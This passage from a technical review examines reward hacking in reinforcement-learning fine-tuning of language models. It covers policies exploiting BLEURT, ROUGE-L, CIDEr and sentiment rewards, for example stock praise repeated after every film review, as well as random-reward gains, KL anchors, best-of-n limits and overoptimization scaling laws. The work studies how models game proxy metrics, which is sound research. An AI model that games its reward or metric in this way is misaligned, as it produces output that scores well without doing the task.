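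Yet Paulus and colleagues suppressed the fragments by giving the ordinary loss a relative weight of only 0.0016. One possible reason is that the fragments were a habit spread over many words. The ordinary loss adds up over positions, so a habit that displaces the human wording at $k$ positions increases the loss about $k$ times as much as one that displaces it at a single position. The difference in ROUGE-L between the two runs was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, the added loss outweighs a ROUGE-L gain of that size once the fragments affect about 14 of a summary's 53 tokens.

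Yan and colleagues likewise prevented the collapse in the BLEURT run by mixing in the ordinary loss. In both cases, the anchor worked against a loophole that training was known to reach.

### Taking a KL penalty away

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) varied the penalty in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. In their main test, GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, received the start of a film review and had to continue it positively. The reward was the score from a classifier that measures how positive a text is. They trained the model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model's output probabilities.

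During training, their program raised $\beta$ when the divergence from the initial model was above a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 4% at a time. A higher target therefore lets the trained model move further from the initial one. The table gives averages over five runs. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the text higher probability, so lower values suggest more natural writing.

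| Target divergence | Positive sentiment | Perplexity | Word pairs that occur only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Without the penalty, the policy learned to write stock praise that fits any film. One continuation repeated "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" regardless of what the review had been about. The policy's reward was much higher, and its writing was much less varied.

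People rated 100 continuations from each model and found those from the model trained without the penalty more positive, at 4.36 compared with 3.58, so the classifier was right about their tone. Coherence fell modestly, from 3.46 to 3.16, and the raters agreed poorly with one another. Rating continuations one at a time may also understate the damage, because a reader who sees the praise once can't tell that the model repeats it after every review.

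Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested their own method, NLPO, which lets the policy sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability under a recent copy of the policy. With the KL penalty, NLPO did about as well as PPO or slightly better. Without the penalty, sentiment reached 0.858 and perplexity 41.4, so the restriction did not stop the stock praise. Guo and colleagues had prevented broken captions by restricting the choice of words, but they used a fixed list taken from human captions. NLPO's list changes with the policy, and praise was common in film reviews from the start.

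The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its initial model, so its usefulness depends on how good that model is. In another task, the model had to write a sensible sentence containing a given set of words. The initial model was T5, a general text model with 220 million parameters that could not yet do this. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to repeat the given words despite the KL penalty. The initial model already used 91% of the given words while scoring almost zero on BLEU, so it was probably close to repeating them before training began. Supervised training on human-written sentences before the reinforcement learning solved the problem.

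The group classed this task and the film reviews as easy to exploit, but not news summarization or English–German translation. The standard runs on all four tasks included the KL penalty. The summarization result is consistent with that of Paulus and colleagues, whose policy failed only without an anchor, but the models and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Ties that nobody adds on purpose

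A run without a penalty can still stay near its starting point. Low learning rates and short runs limit how far the weights move. Early stopping can return the initial model unchanged, as it did in one of Choshen and colleagues' runs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also found that rounding often erased small updates in bfloat16, a compact number format that stores few digits. Training with a more precise format changed more of the weights but gave the same performance.

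A low learning rate does little to keep a policy from finding a loophole that is close to the original model's behavior. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained on the film reviews for 64,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. If each step is one token, as in their description of the task, that is about 1,300 continuations of 48 tokens. Without the KL penalty, the policy still learned the stock praise.

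Early stopping on the reward metric ends a run when the score on unseen text stops rising. If a loophole also works on unseen text, the score keeps rising as the policy exploits it, and the run continues. Yan and colleagues used such a rule and kept a BLEURT-trained model that had already collapsed. Early stopping therefore keeps a policy near the initial model mainly when the policy cannot raise the score further.

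Shenfeld and colleagues studied a subtler tie to the original model that comes from sampling. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from other sources, and others used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning runs had stayed closer to the initial model and kept more of its other abilities.

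GRPO samples answers from the policy itself and penalizes wrong ones, and either feature could have produced this. On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained with REINFORCE on correct answers only, which removes the penalties, and the model stayed about as close to the original as it did with GRPO. A method that penalized wrong answers but took all its examples from elsewhere drifted like supervised fine-tuning, so sampling from the policy was what kept the model close.

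For example, suppose an initial model gives a wrong answer A a probability of 0.6 and two correct answers, B and C, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding every A leaves B with 0.75 and C with 0.25. This is the closest policy to the initial model that is always correct, at a distance of $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that all use C gives a policy $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats, away.

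The group proved that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the nearest policy that is always correct. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that each update fits the sampled correct answers almost completely. With small steps on a softmax, B's probability keeps growing relative to C's, because more likely tokens receive larger updates. The divergence then approaches $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats, still far less than 2.30. In a toy experiment on classifying digits as odd or even, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the initial model preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. Sampling from the policy therefore favors nearby solutions but does not guarantee the nearest one.

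The theorem doesn't cover BLEU, because BLEU gives partial credit. If a strange text scores higher than every normal one, the policy with the highest average reward produces the strange text, however far it is from the original model's usual output. The theorem is still relevant to BLEU when texts tie. If a shuffled sentence scores exactly as high as a normal one, policy gradient favors the normal one, which starts out far more probable.

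A KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on BLEU leaves sentences intact, because neither Choshen and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues used one. Unplanned ties to the original model are harder to rule out because every run has some, but those in Yan and colleagues' runs did not stop the BLEURT policy from producing the hotel review.

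## Large language models trained on BLEU and on random rewards

Open-ended writing is a hard test for BLEU because a model can't predict the reference, so stock phrases common to many answers might be the safest way to score. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended tasks, with BLEU as the reward. The models got better at following instructions and did not collapse into nonsense. Random rewards did not produce this improvement, although they had raised some models' scores in mathematics.

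### Why BLEU agrees with human preferences

Developers usually train a language model to follow instructions by using a reward model, a network that has learned from many human judgments how to score an answer. Chang and colleagues tested whether BLEU could do the same job on about 890 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to one request and choose the better one. Other language models wrote the reference answers. The table shows how often each rule's choice matched the user's.

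| Rule | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

With this many comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five good references comes close to the reward models. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would make the gap even smaller. BLEU reached over 72% with a single reference by Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o.

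A strong model's reference usually has the right facts in the requested format, so an answer that shares these also shares word sequences with the reference and tends to get a higher BLEU score. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, stated once in Ukrainian and once in English. Like the reference, the better answer had a heading for each language and the right figure, 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, while the other answer, which gave wrong figures, scored 0.10.

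Agreement also fell as the difference in length between the references and the answers grew. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different.

All of these answers came from ordinary chatbots, so the 74% agreement doesn't show that BLEU is safe to optimize. Jon and Bojar also found BLEU a passable guide among a translation system's own outputs, but their search made it a bad one.

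### Choosing requests with room to improve

For training, Chang's group drew 50,000 English requests from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. Most of the requests involved writing. People wrote 45% of the reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The group ran the initial model on all the requests and kept the 5,000 on which its answers scored lowest on BLEU.

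The choice of training requests made a large difference. In a smaller test with 1,000 requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.3 after training on the requests with the lowest BLEU scores, and to 40.7 after training on random ones. It fell to 33.4 after training on requests where BLEU was already high.

The initial models had learned to continue text but had not gone through their developer's instruction training, and their output was sometimes unrelated to the request. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a programming exercise about fruit baskets with some Korean in it. Almost any relevant answer would score higher on BLEU, so the policy could improve its score a lot without exploiting the metric's loopholes. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation model had similar room to improve when applied to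 a new domain.

### How GRPO turns group scores into updates

For each batch, Chang's policy generated eight answers of at most 512 tokens to each of four requests. As in the translation runs, GRPO turned each answer's score into an advantage by subtracting the average score of its group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer received that answer's advantage.

Suppose the eight scores are 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.16. The average is 0.07 and the standard deviation is about 0.035, so the best answer gets an advantage of 2.5 and the worst gets −0.8. Scores ten times as large would give the same advantages, so GRPO can learn from BLEU even when all the scores are tiny. In the picture-story experiment by Wang and colleagues, sensible stories scored close to zero on BLEU and the policy learned little. Rescaling within groups might have helped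 there, though it also magnifies meaningless differences.

GRPO usually reuses a batch of answers for several updates, and a clipping rule limits how far these can go. For each token, the program computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With an advantage $A$, the token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

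to the objective, where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

### BLEU against a reward model and a random reward

The group trained each initial model on the same 5,000 requests in several ways. A full reinforcement-learning run took 1,250 steps. GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, judged the answers on four benchmarks of demanding user requests. The first five columns of figures are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the last is for the 3-billion-parameter version.

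| Training | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average, 7B | Average, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Random reward | 65.0 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 53.2 | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| Supervised, one pass | 67.3 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 | 32.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 72.1 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 37.7 |
| BLEU | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 | 33.8 |
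| 8-billion reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 | 36.2 |

For the larger model, BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model. For the smaller one, BLEU produced a little over half of the reward model's gain. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which needed supervised training before it could handle requests, went from 29.1 to 32.2 with BLEU and to 31.6 with the reward model. When supervised training on the references ran for as many steps as BLEU training, it did at least as well for both Qwen models, so BLEU's advantage over a single supervised pass may come partly from the longer training.

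The BLEU reward beat the random reward by 9.3 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.0 on the smaller one, so the policy clearly learned from the content of the reward. In the 2019 translation experiment, by contrast, BLEU and a constant reward produced practically the same gain.

The judge never used BLEU, so a text that exploited BLEU would have scored well only if it also fooled the judge. On WildBench's creative tasks, where comparison with a single reference should be least reliable, the larger model's score rose from 51.3 to 66.7 with BLEU training and to 67.2 with reward-model training.

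### Looking for exploitation

Chang and colleagues worried that a reward based on matching word sequences would be easy to exploit, so they had two people compare 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. Both annotators were co-authors, but they hadn't seen any outputs before and didn't know which version had written which answer. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%.

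Those percentages count ties as wins for the BLEU-trained model. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, so if more than 5% of that annotator's verdicts were ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. The annotators agreed only fairly well. The test is too small to distinguish two similar models, but the annotators would have noticed broken text at once.

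A program also extracted the factual claims from the larger model's answers and searched the web for support. On two sets of questions, the BLEU-trained version did better than the versions trained with a reward model and with supervised training. On a third set, it did about as well as the reward-model version. Answers made of stock phrases that fit any request would have done badly on this test.

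Answer length and repetition also show little sign of a loophole. On the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 686 tokens per answer after BLEU training, 554 after reward-model training and 947 after supervised training. Its rate of repeated phrases was 15.5% after BLEU training, 13.2% after reward-model training and 20.1% after supervised training. With Llama, BLEU produced the shortest answers of the three methods. Smoothed sentence-level BLEU had made Nakov and colleagues' translations too short, but BLEU training did not consistently shorten or lengthen these models' answers.

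After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%, though this opening is rare in the initial models and occurs in under 1% of the references. The group doubts that this is reward hacking and suspects that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from the model's original training. One extra word hardly changes a long answer's BLEU score, so the reward does little to discourage the habit. Training with a reward model had the same effect, but with "Sure!".

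Training went worst with Gemini's references. In the 1,000-request test, the 7-billion-parameter model's average ended at 34.6, almost where it started, and its ArenaHard v1 score fell from 16.2 to 10.1. With Claude's references, the average was 42.4. Length may be the cause. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write only 512 in training. Against a reference of average length, the brevity penalty would take about 27% off the score of even a 512-token answer, and more off a shorter one, so the policy could have raised its score by padding answers up to the limit. It could exploit that loophole without knowing the reference's wording. This explanation is a guess, which one could check by reading the answers.

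One possible reason the policy didn't fall back on stock phrases with the other references is that BLEU also counts longer matches. Suppose a generic text matches half of the reference's single words, 5% of the pairs, 0.2% of the triples and 0.05% of the runs of four. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions, about 0.013, far below the 0.18 of the good answer about world population. Training on METEOR and ROUGE-L, which give much more credit for single common words, had produced jumbled words in the picture stories. Language models wrote over half of the references and tend to organize their answers in similar ways, so the references may also have been more predictable than you would expect from the requests.

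However, the runs lasted only 1,250 steps, and the models date from 2024. A stronger policy trained for longer might still find loopholes.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

The random-reward arm tested an effect that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had found in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The initial model solved 49.4%. These are the gains in percentage points:

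| An answer earned the reward if | Gain |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the initial model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about mathematics, produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models gained little from uninformative rewards, and some got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which Chang's group also used, made clear gains only with rewards that were not random.

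Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to more frequent use of Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain.

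The group got a similar improvement without any training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. The training had mainly brought out a skill the model already had.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question how researchers measure the starting point in such studies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the initial model when the initial model's prompt includes a few worked examples, which are easy to add. A gain over a badly prompted model may be largely due to the bad prompt.

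### Clipping or memory?

Random rewards should cancel out, because the answers in each group get positive or negative advantages by chance and the average push on any token is zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops. A token at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the rule never limits its increase. Over many updates, the policy would then favor what it already tends to write.

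Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways, either switching it off or changing the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update and the ratio stayed at 1. Without clipping, the share of answers with code did not rise in the same way, and the score went up in some runs and down in others, depending on the random seed. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

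Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derived an upper limit on clipping's effect and concluded that the effect is too small for the policy to learn anything from it. In their account, clipping lowers entropy, but lower entropy alone doesn't improve the answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, which a behavior peculiar to Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. But they cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

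A rival explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. If the model has memorized many solutions, anything that makes it more likely to reproduce them will raise its score. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test without this contamination.

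Shao's results partly fit this account. On AIME 2024, whose problems the model could have seen, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than all the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The two accounts are compatible. Clipping could explain why training favors familiar answers, and memory why those answers are so often right. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

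### Compared with the constant reward of 2019

Both controls show that a reward without information can improve a score by strengthening what the model already prefers. Choshen and colleagues used REINFORCE and gave every output a reward of 1, so each sampled token gained probability. A constant reward has no effect in GRPO, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues confirmed this with a run in which no answer received a reward. When each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, the score rose as much as with a fifty-fifty chance, though at a different speed.

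The effect also differs in size, at 0.41 BLEU points for the translation model and 21.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen2.5-Math had two styles of solving problems, and the one it already used more often was far better. A trained translation model does not have two ways of translating, one twice as accurate as the other.

Strengthening a model's usual behavior helps only if that behavior is good. Random rewards did nothing for the larger model in Chang's experiment and harmed the smaller one, perhaps because an initial model that often fails to follow requests has no good behavior to strengthen.

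### Does training reach beyond the initial model?

These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, an effect often called sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

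$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model more reliable but reduce the number of problems it solves when it has many attempts. Suppose the initial model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but the average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.51.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the initial models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter initial model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

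Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the initial model's advantage at large $k$. The group read its reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Six policy-gradient methods gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the initial model still did better at large $k$. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, so keeping the policy near its starting point didn't preserve the variety of its answers.

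Yue's group left open whether much longer training could make a model surpass its initial version. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, is the best-known case that it can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same case for a curriculum, in which the training tasks follow a planned order. If either is right, the ceiling that Yue's group found comes from the way they and others trained their models, and a different training method can raise it.

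### What pass@k says about loopholes

Correct answers and exploits can differ greatly in how rare they are and in how training reaches them, so the ceiling may not apply to BLEU. A policy might find a loophole that the initial model wouldn't produce in a few hundred attempts.

An exploit can be much easier to learn than a correct answer that is equally rare. Chang's full run sampled 40,000 answers, eight for each of 5,000 requests. If the initial model solves a given problem once in a thousand attempts, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of including a solution, and that solution may help little with other problems. But a trick that works on any request and turns up once in a thousand answers would appear about 40 times during the run. If it far outscored the other seven answers each time, it would get an advantage of about 2.6, and all 40 updates would push the same weights in the same direction.

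Other exploits are far too rare for pass@k to measure. At $k=1{,}024$, it can detect answers with a probability of roughly one in a thousand or higher. The strange translation in the earlier KL example had a probability of one in $10^{26}$, so no feasible number of samples would show whether the initial model could write it.

The rewards also differ. An answer in mathematics earns either 1 or 0, while BLEU and the neural metrics give partial credit. Partial credit can lead a policy step by step to a text it would never have sampled at the start, as probably happened with BLEURT's hotel review.

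## What the cases have in common: when a loophole is within reach

Training found loopholes in BLEURT, CIDEr, SPICE, METEOR and ROUGE-L, but nobody has observed a policy scrambling its sentences to raise BLEU. The experiments also differed in task, optimizer and anchor, so the table compares the main ones. "Not measured" means that no paper measured the figure, and "not checked" means that nobody looked for loopholes in the outputs.

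| Metric and loophole | Needs the reference? | Probability under the initial model | Anchor | Search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, broken word order (Smith and colleagues) | yes | not measured | none | 34 million attempted edits, reference visible | found |
| BLEU, broken word order (Jon and Bojar) | yes | not measured | none | 300 generations of 2,000 texts, reference visible | found |
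| BLEU, broken word order (Jon and Bojar) | yes | not measured | none | same search, reference hidden | not found |
| ChrF, distorted text (Jon and Bojar) | no | not measured | none | same search, reference hidden | found |
| BLEU, broken word order (Choshen and colleagues) | yes | not measured | early stopping | REINFORCE, seven days | not checked |
| BLEU, broken word order (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | yes | not measured | none in the objective | policy gradient and MRT | not checked |
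| BLEU, broken word order (Yan and colleagues) | yes | not measured | choice of the best version | MRT, 12 candidates | not found |
| BLEURT, hotel review (Yan and colleagues) | no | not measured | choice of the best version | MRT, 12 candidates | found |
| CIDEr, broken endings (Guo and colleagues) | no | none in finished captions; sampling rate not measured | none | policy gradient | found |
| ROUGE-L, fragments (Paulus and colleagues) | no | not measured | none | self-critical training | found |
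| ROUGE-L, fragments (Paulus and colleagues) | no | not measured | ordinary loss | self-critical training | not found |
| MetricX, wrong language (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues) | no | 7.7% | KL penalty, weight 0.01 | GRPO | found |
| BLEU, broken word order (Chang and colleagues) | yes | not measured | short run | GRPO, 40,000 answers | not found |

Every loophole that a trained policy found can be exploited without reading the reference. Broken word order raised the score only for the two search programs that could read the reference. Of the five BLEU cases where the optimizer could not read it, three showed no exploit, and nobody checked the other two.

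The amount of search does not explain the outcomes, since twelve candidates were enough to find a loophole in BLEURT, while 300 generations were not enough to find one in BLEU with the reference hidden. Anchors mattered in the ROUGE-L comparison, but they do not explain the difference between BLEU and BLEURT, because Yan and colleagues used the same setup for both.

The probability column is almost empty. This is a serious gap, because the BLEU training runs alone can't show whether the rarity of the loopholes or the hidden reference kept the policy from exploiting them.

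### The chance of ever sampling a loophole

If a policy writes a certain output with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If an output has probability $p=10^{-9}$ per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N=10^7$ samples is about 1%. An even chance would take roughly 690 million samples. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 19.3 million outputs from 325 training runs on programming problems. That many samples would have only a 1.9% chance of including an output this rare.

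The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but training changes it whenever a partial version of the exploit already scores higher. Suppose an exploit combines three independent choices, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If only the full combination raises the score, the policy needs a billion samples on average to produce it once. But if each choice raises the score by itself, the policy produces each one about once in a thousand samples and can learn them one at a time.

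Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that exploits took hold after the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards for them. At 500 rewards per choice, a policy that learned the three choices one at a time would need 1.5 million samples, well within a budget of ten million. Broken and padded captions probably developed this way.

Partial versions of an exploit can also score lower, and then training makes the exploit rarer than it was at the start. For example, cutting a translation at the wrong place breaks n-gram matches, so most first steps towards a scrambled sentence lower the BLEU score.

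### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs from the initial model, without any training. Let $u$ be an output's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the initial model is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

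The formula gives about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$. Researchers long treated it as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the $n$ draws rarely include the same text twice. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The divergence also stays below the bound for a peaked translation model, which often produces the same sentences.

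Their formula for the selected distribution shows why selection can't reach very rare outputs. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, then

$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n\le n\,\pi_0(y)$$

Best-of-$n$ selection therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most $n$. With $n=1{,}000$, a one-in-a-billion output becomes at most a one-in-a-million output, even if the metric scores it above everything else. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise points out that an exploit's initial probability and the number of draws limit the chance that best-of-$n$ will find it.

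The factor of $n$ doesn't limit policy-gradient training in the same way, because it samples from a policy that changes along the way.

### How proxy and true reward come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters. The researchers used its judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized GPT-3 policies against these proxies.

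With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the true reward followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. Both have different values for each curve. The true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The group chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it also fit data up to $n=60{,}000$.

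One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the true score from 0.48 to −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and its true score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves are averages over many questions, and the "true" scores come from a model that makes errors of its own.

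Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n did for the same improvement or decline, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different optimizers. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial model but not the true reward, although the group warns that this result may depend on their training settings. The study used only learned reward models, so it doesn't conflict with the ROUGE-L experiment, where the anchor was a loss on human text.

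Later work has extended these curves. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their account, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

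$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their tests. For their largest dataset, 300,000 comparisons, $\ln M$ is 12.6 nats. Moving the policy further than that would bring little or no real improvement, and the limit comes sooner if many of the comparisons are irrelevant to a given request.

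BLEU isn't trained on comparisons, so this law doesn't apply to it directly. What carries over is that the damage depends on where a metric's errors lie. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a condition for the $n$ at which best-of-n begins to lower the true reward, and a toy case makes the dependence clear. Let the true reward of an output with proxy rank $u$ be $u-u^k$. Quality then rises with the proxy score until roughly the top $1/k$ of outputs, where it collapses. The average true reward of best-of-n is

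$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+k}$$

which is highest at $n=\sqrt{k}$. If the bad region is about the top 1% ($k=100$), the average peaks at 0.82 for $n=10$ and drops to 0.09 for $n=1{,}000$. If the region is about one output in a billion, best-of-1,000 loses only a millionth of its reward to it. Learned reward models apparently make mistakes that a few hundred draws can uncover. BLEU's worst mistakes seem to lie much further out, since choosing the best of 40 translations by BLEU, even with the reference, slightly raised the held-out metric.

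### Drawing an exploit and learning it

A policy can sample an exploit and still learn nothing from it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the average gradient for a single input $x$:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's outputs. If nearly all outputs get the same score, the policy hardly changes, whether that score is high or low. For example, if ordinary outputs score 0.3 and one output with probability $10^{-9}$ scores 1.0, $\sigma$ is only about 0.00002.

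Poor exploration could cause the same slow learning, so the group built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the average gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples whose correct label was initially unlikely, while supervised training learned them quickly. In a simplified model, the time needed for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, compared with $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training.

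The usual ways to encourage exploration didn't help language models either. On a set of questions about stories, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a test reward of 0.116, and with a temperature of 1.5 it reached 0.118. Higher learning rates lowered the reward, and a bonus for high entropy didn't raise it. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.544. On some datasets, a supervised phase on 1% of the inputs led to 96% of the reward that followed a full supervised phase.

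These experiments used PPO. GRPO magnifies small differences within a group of samples, but it still can't learn from an exploit that no sample in the group contains.

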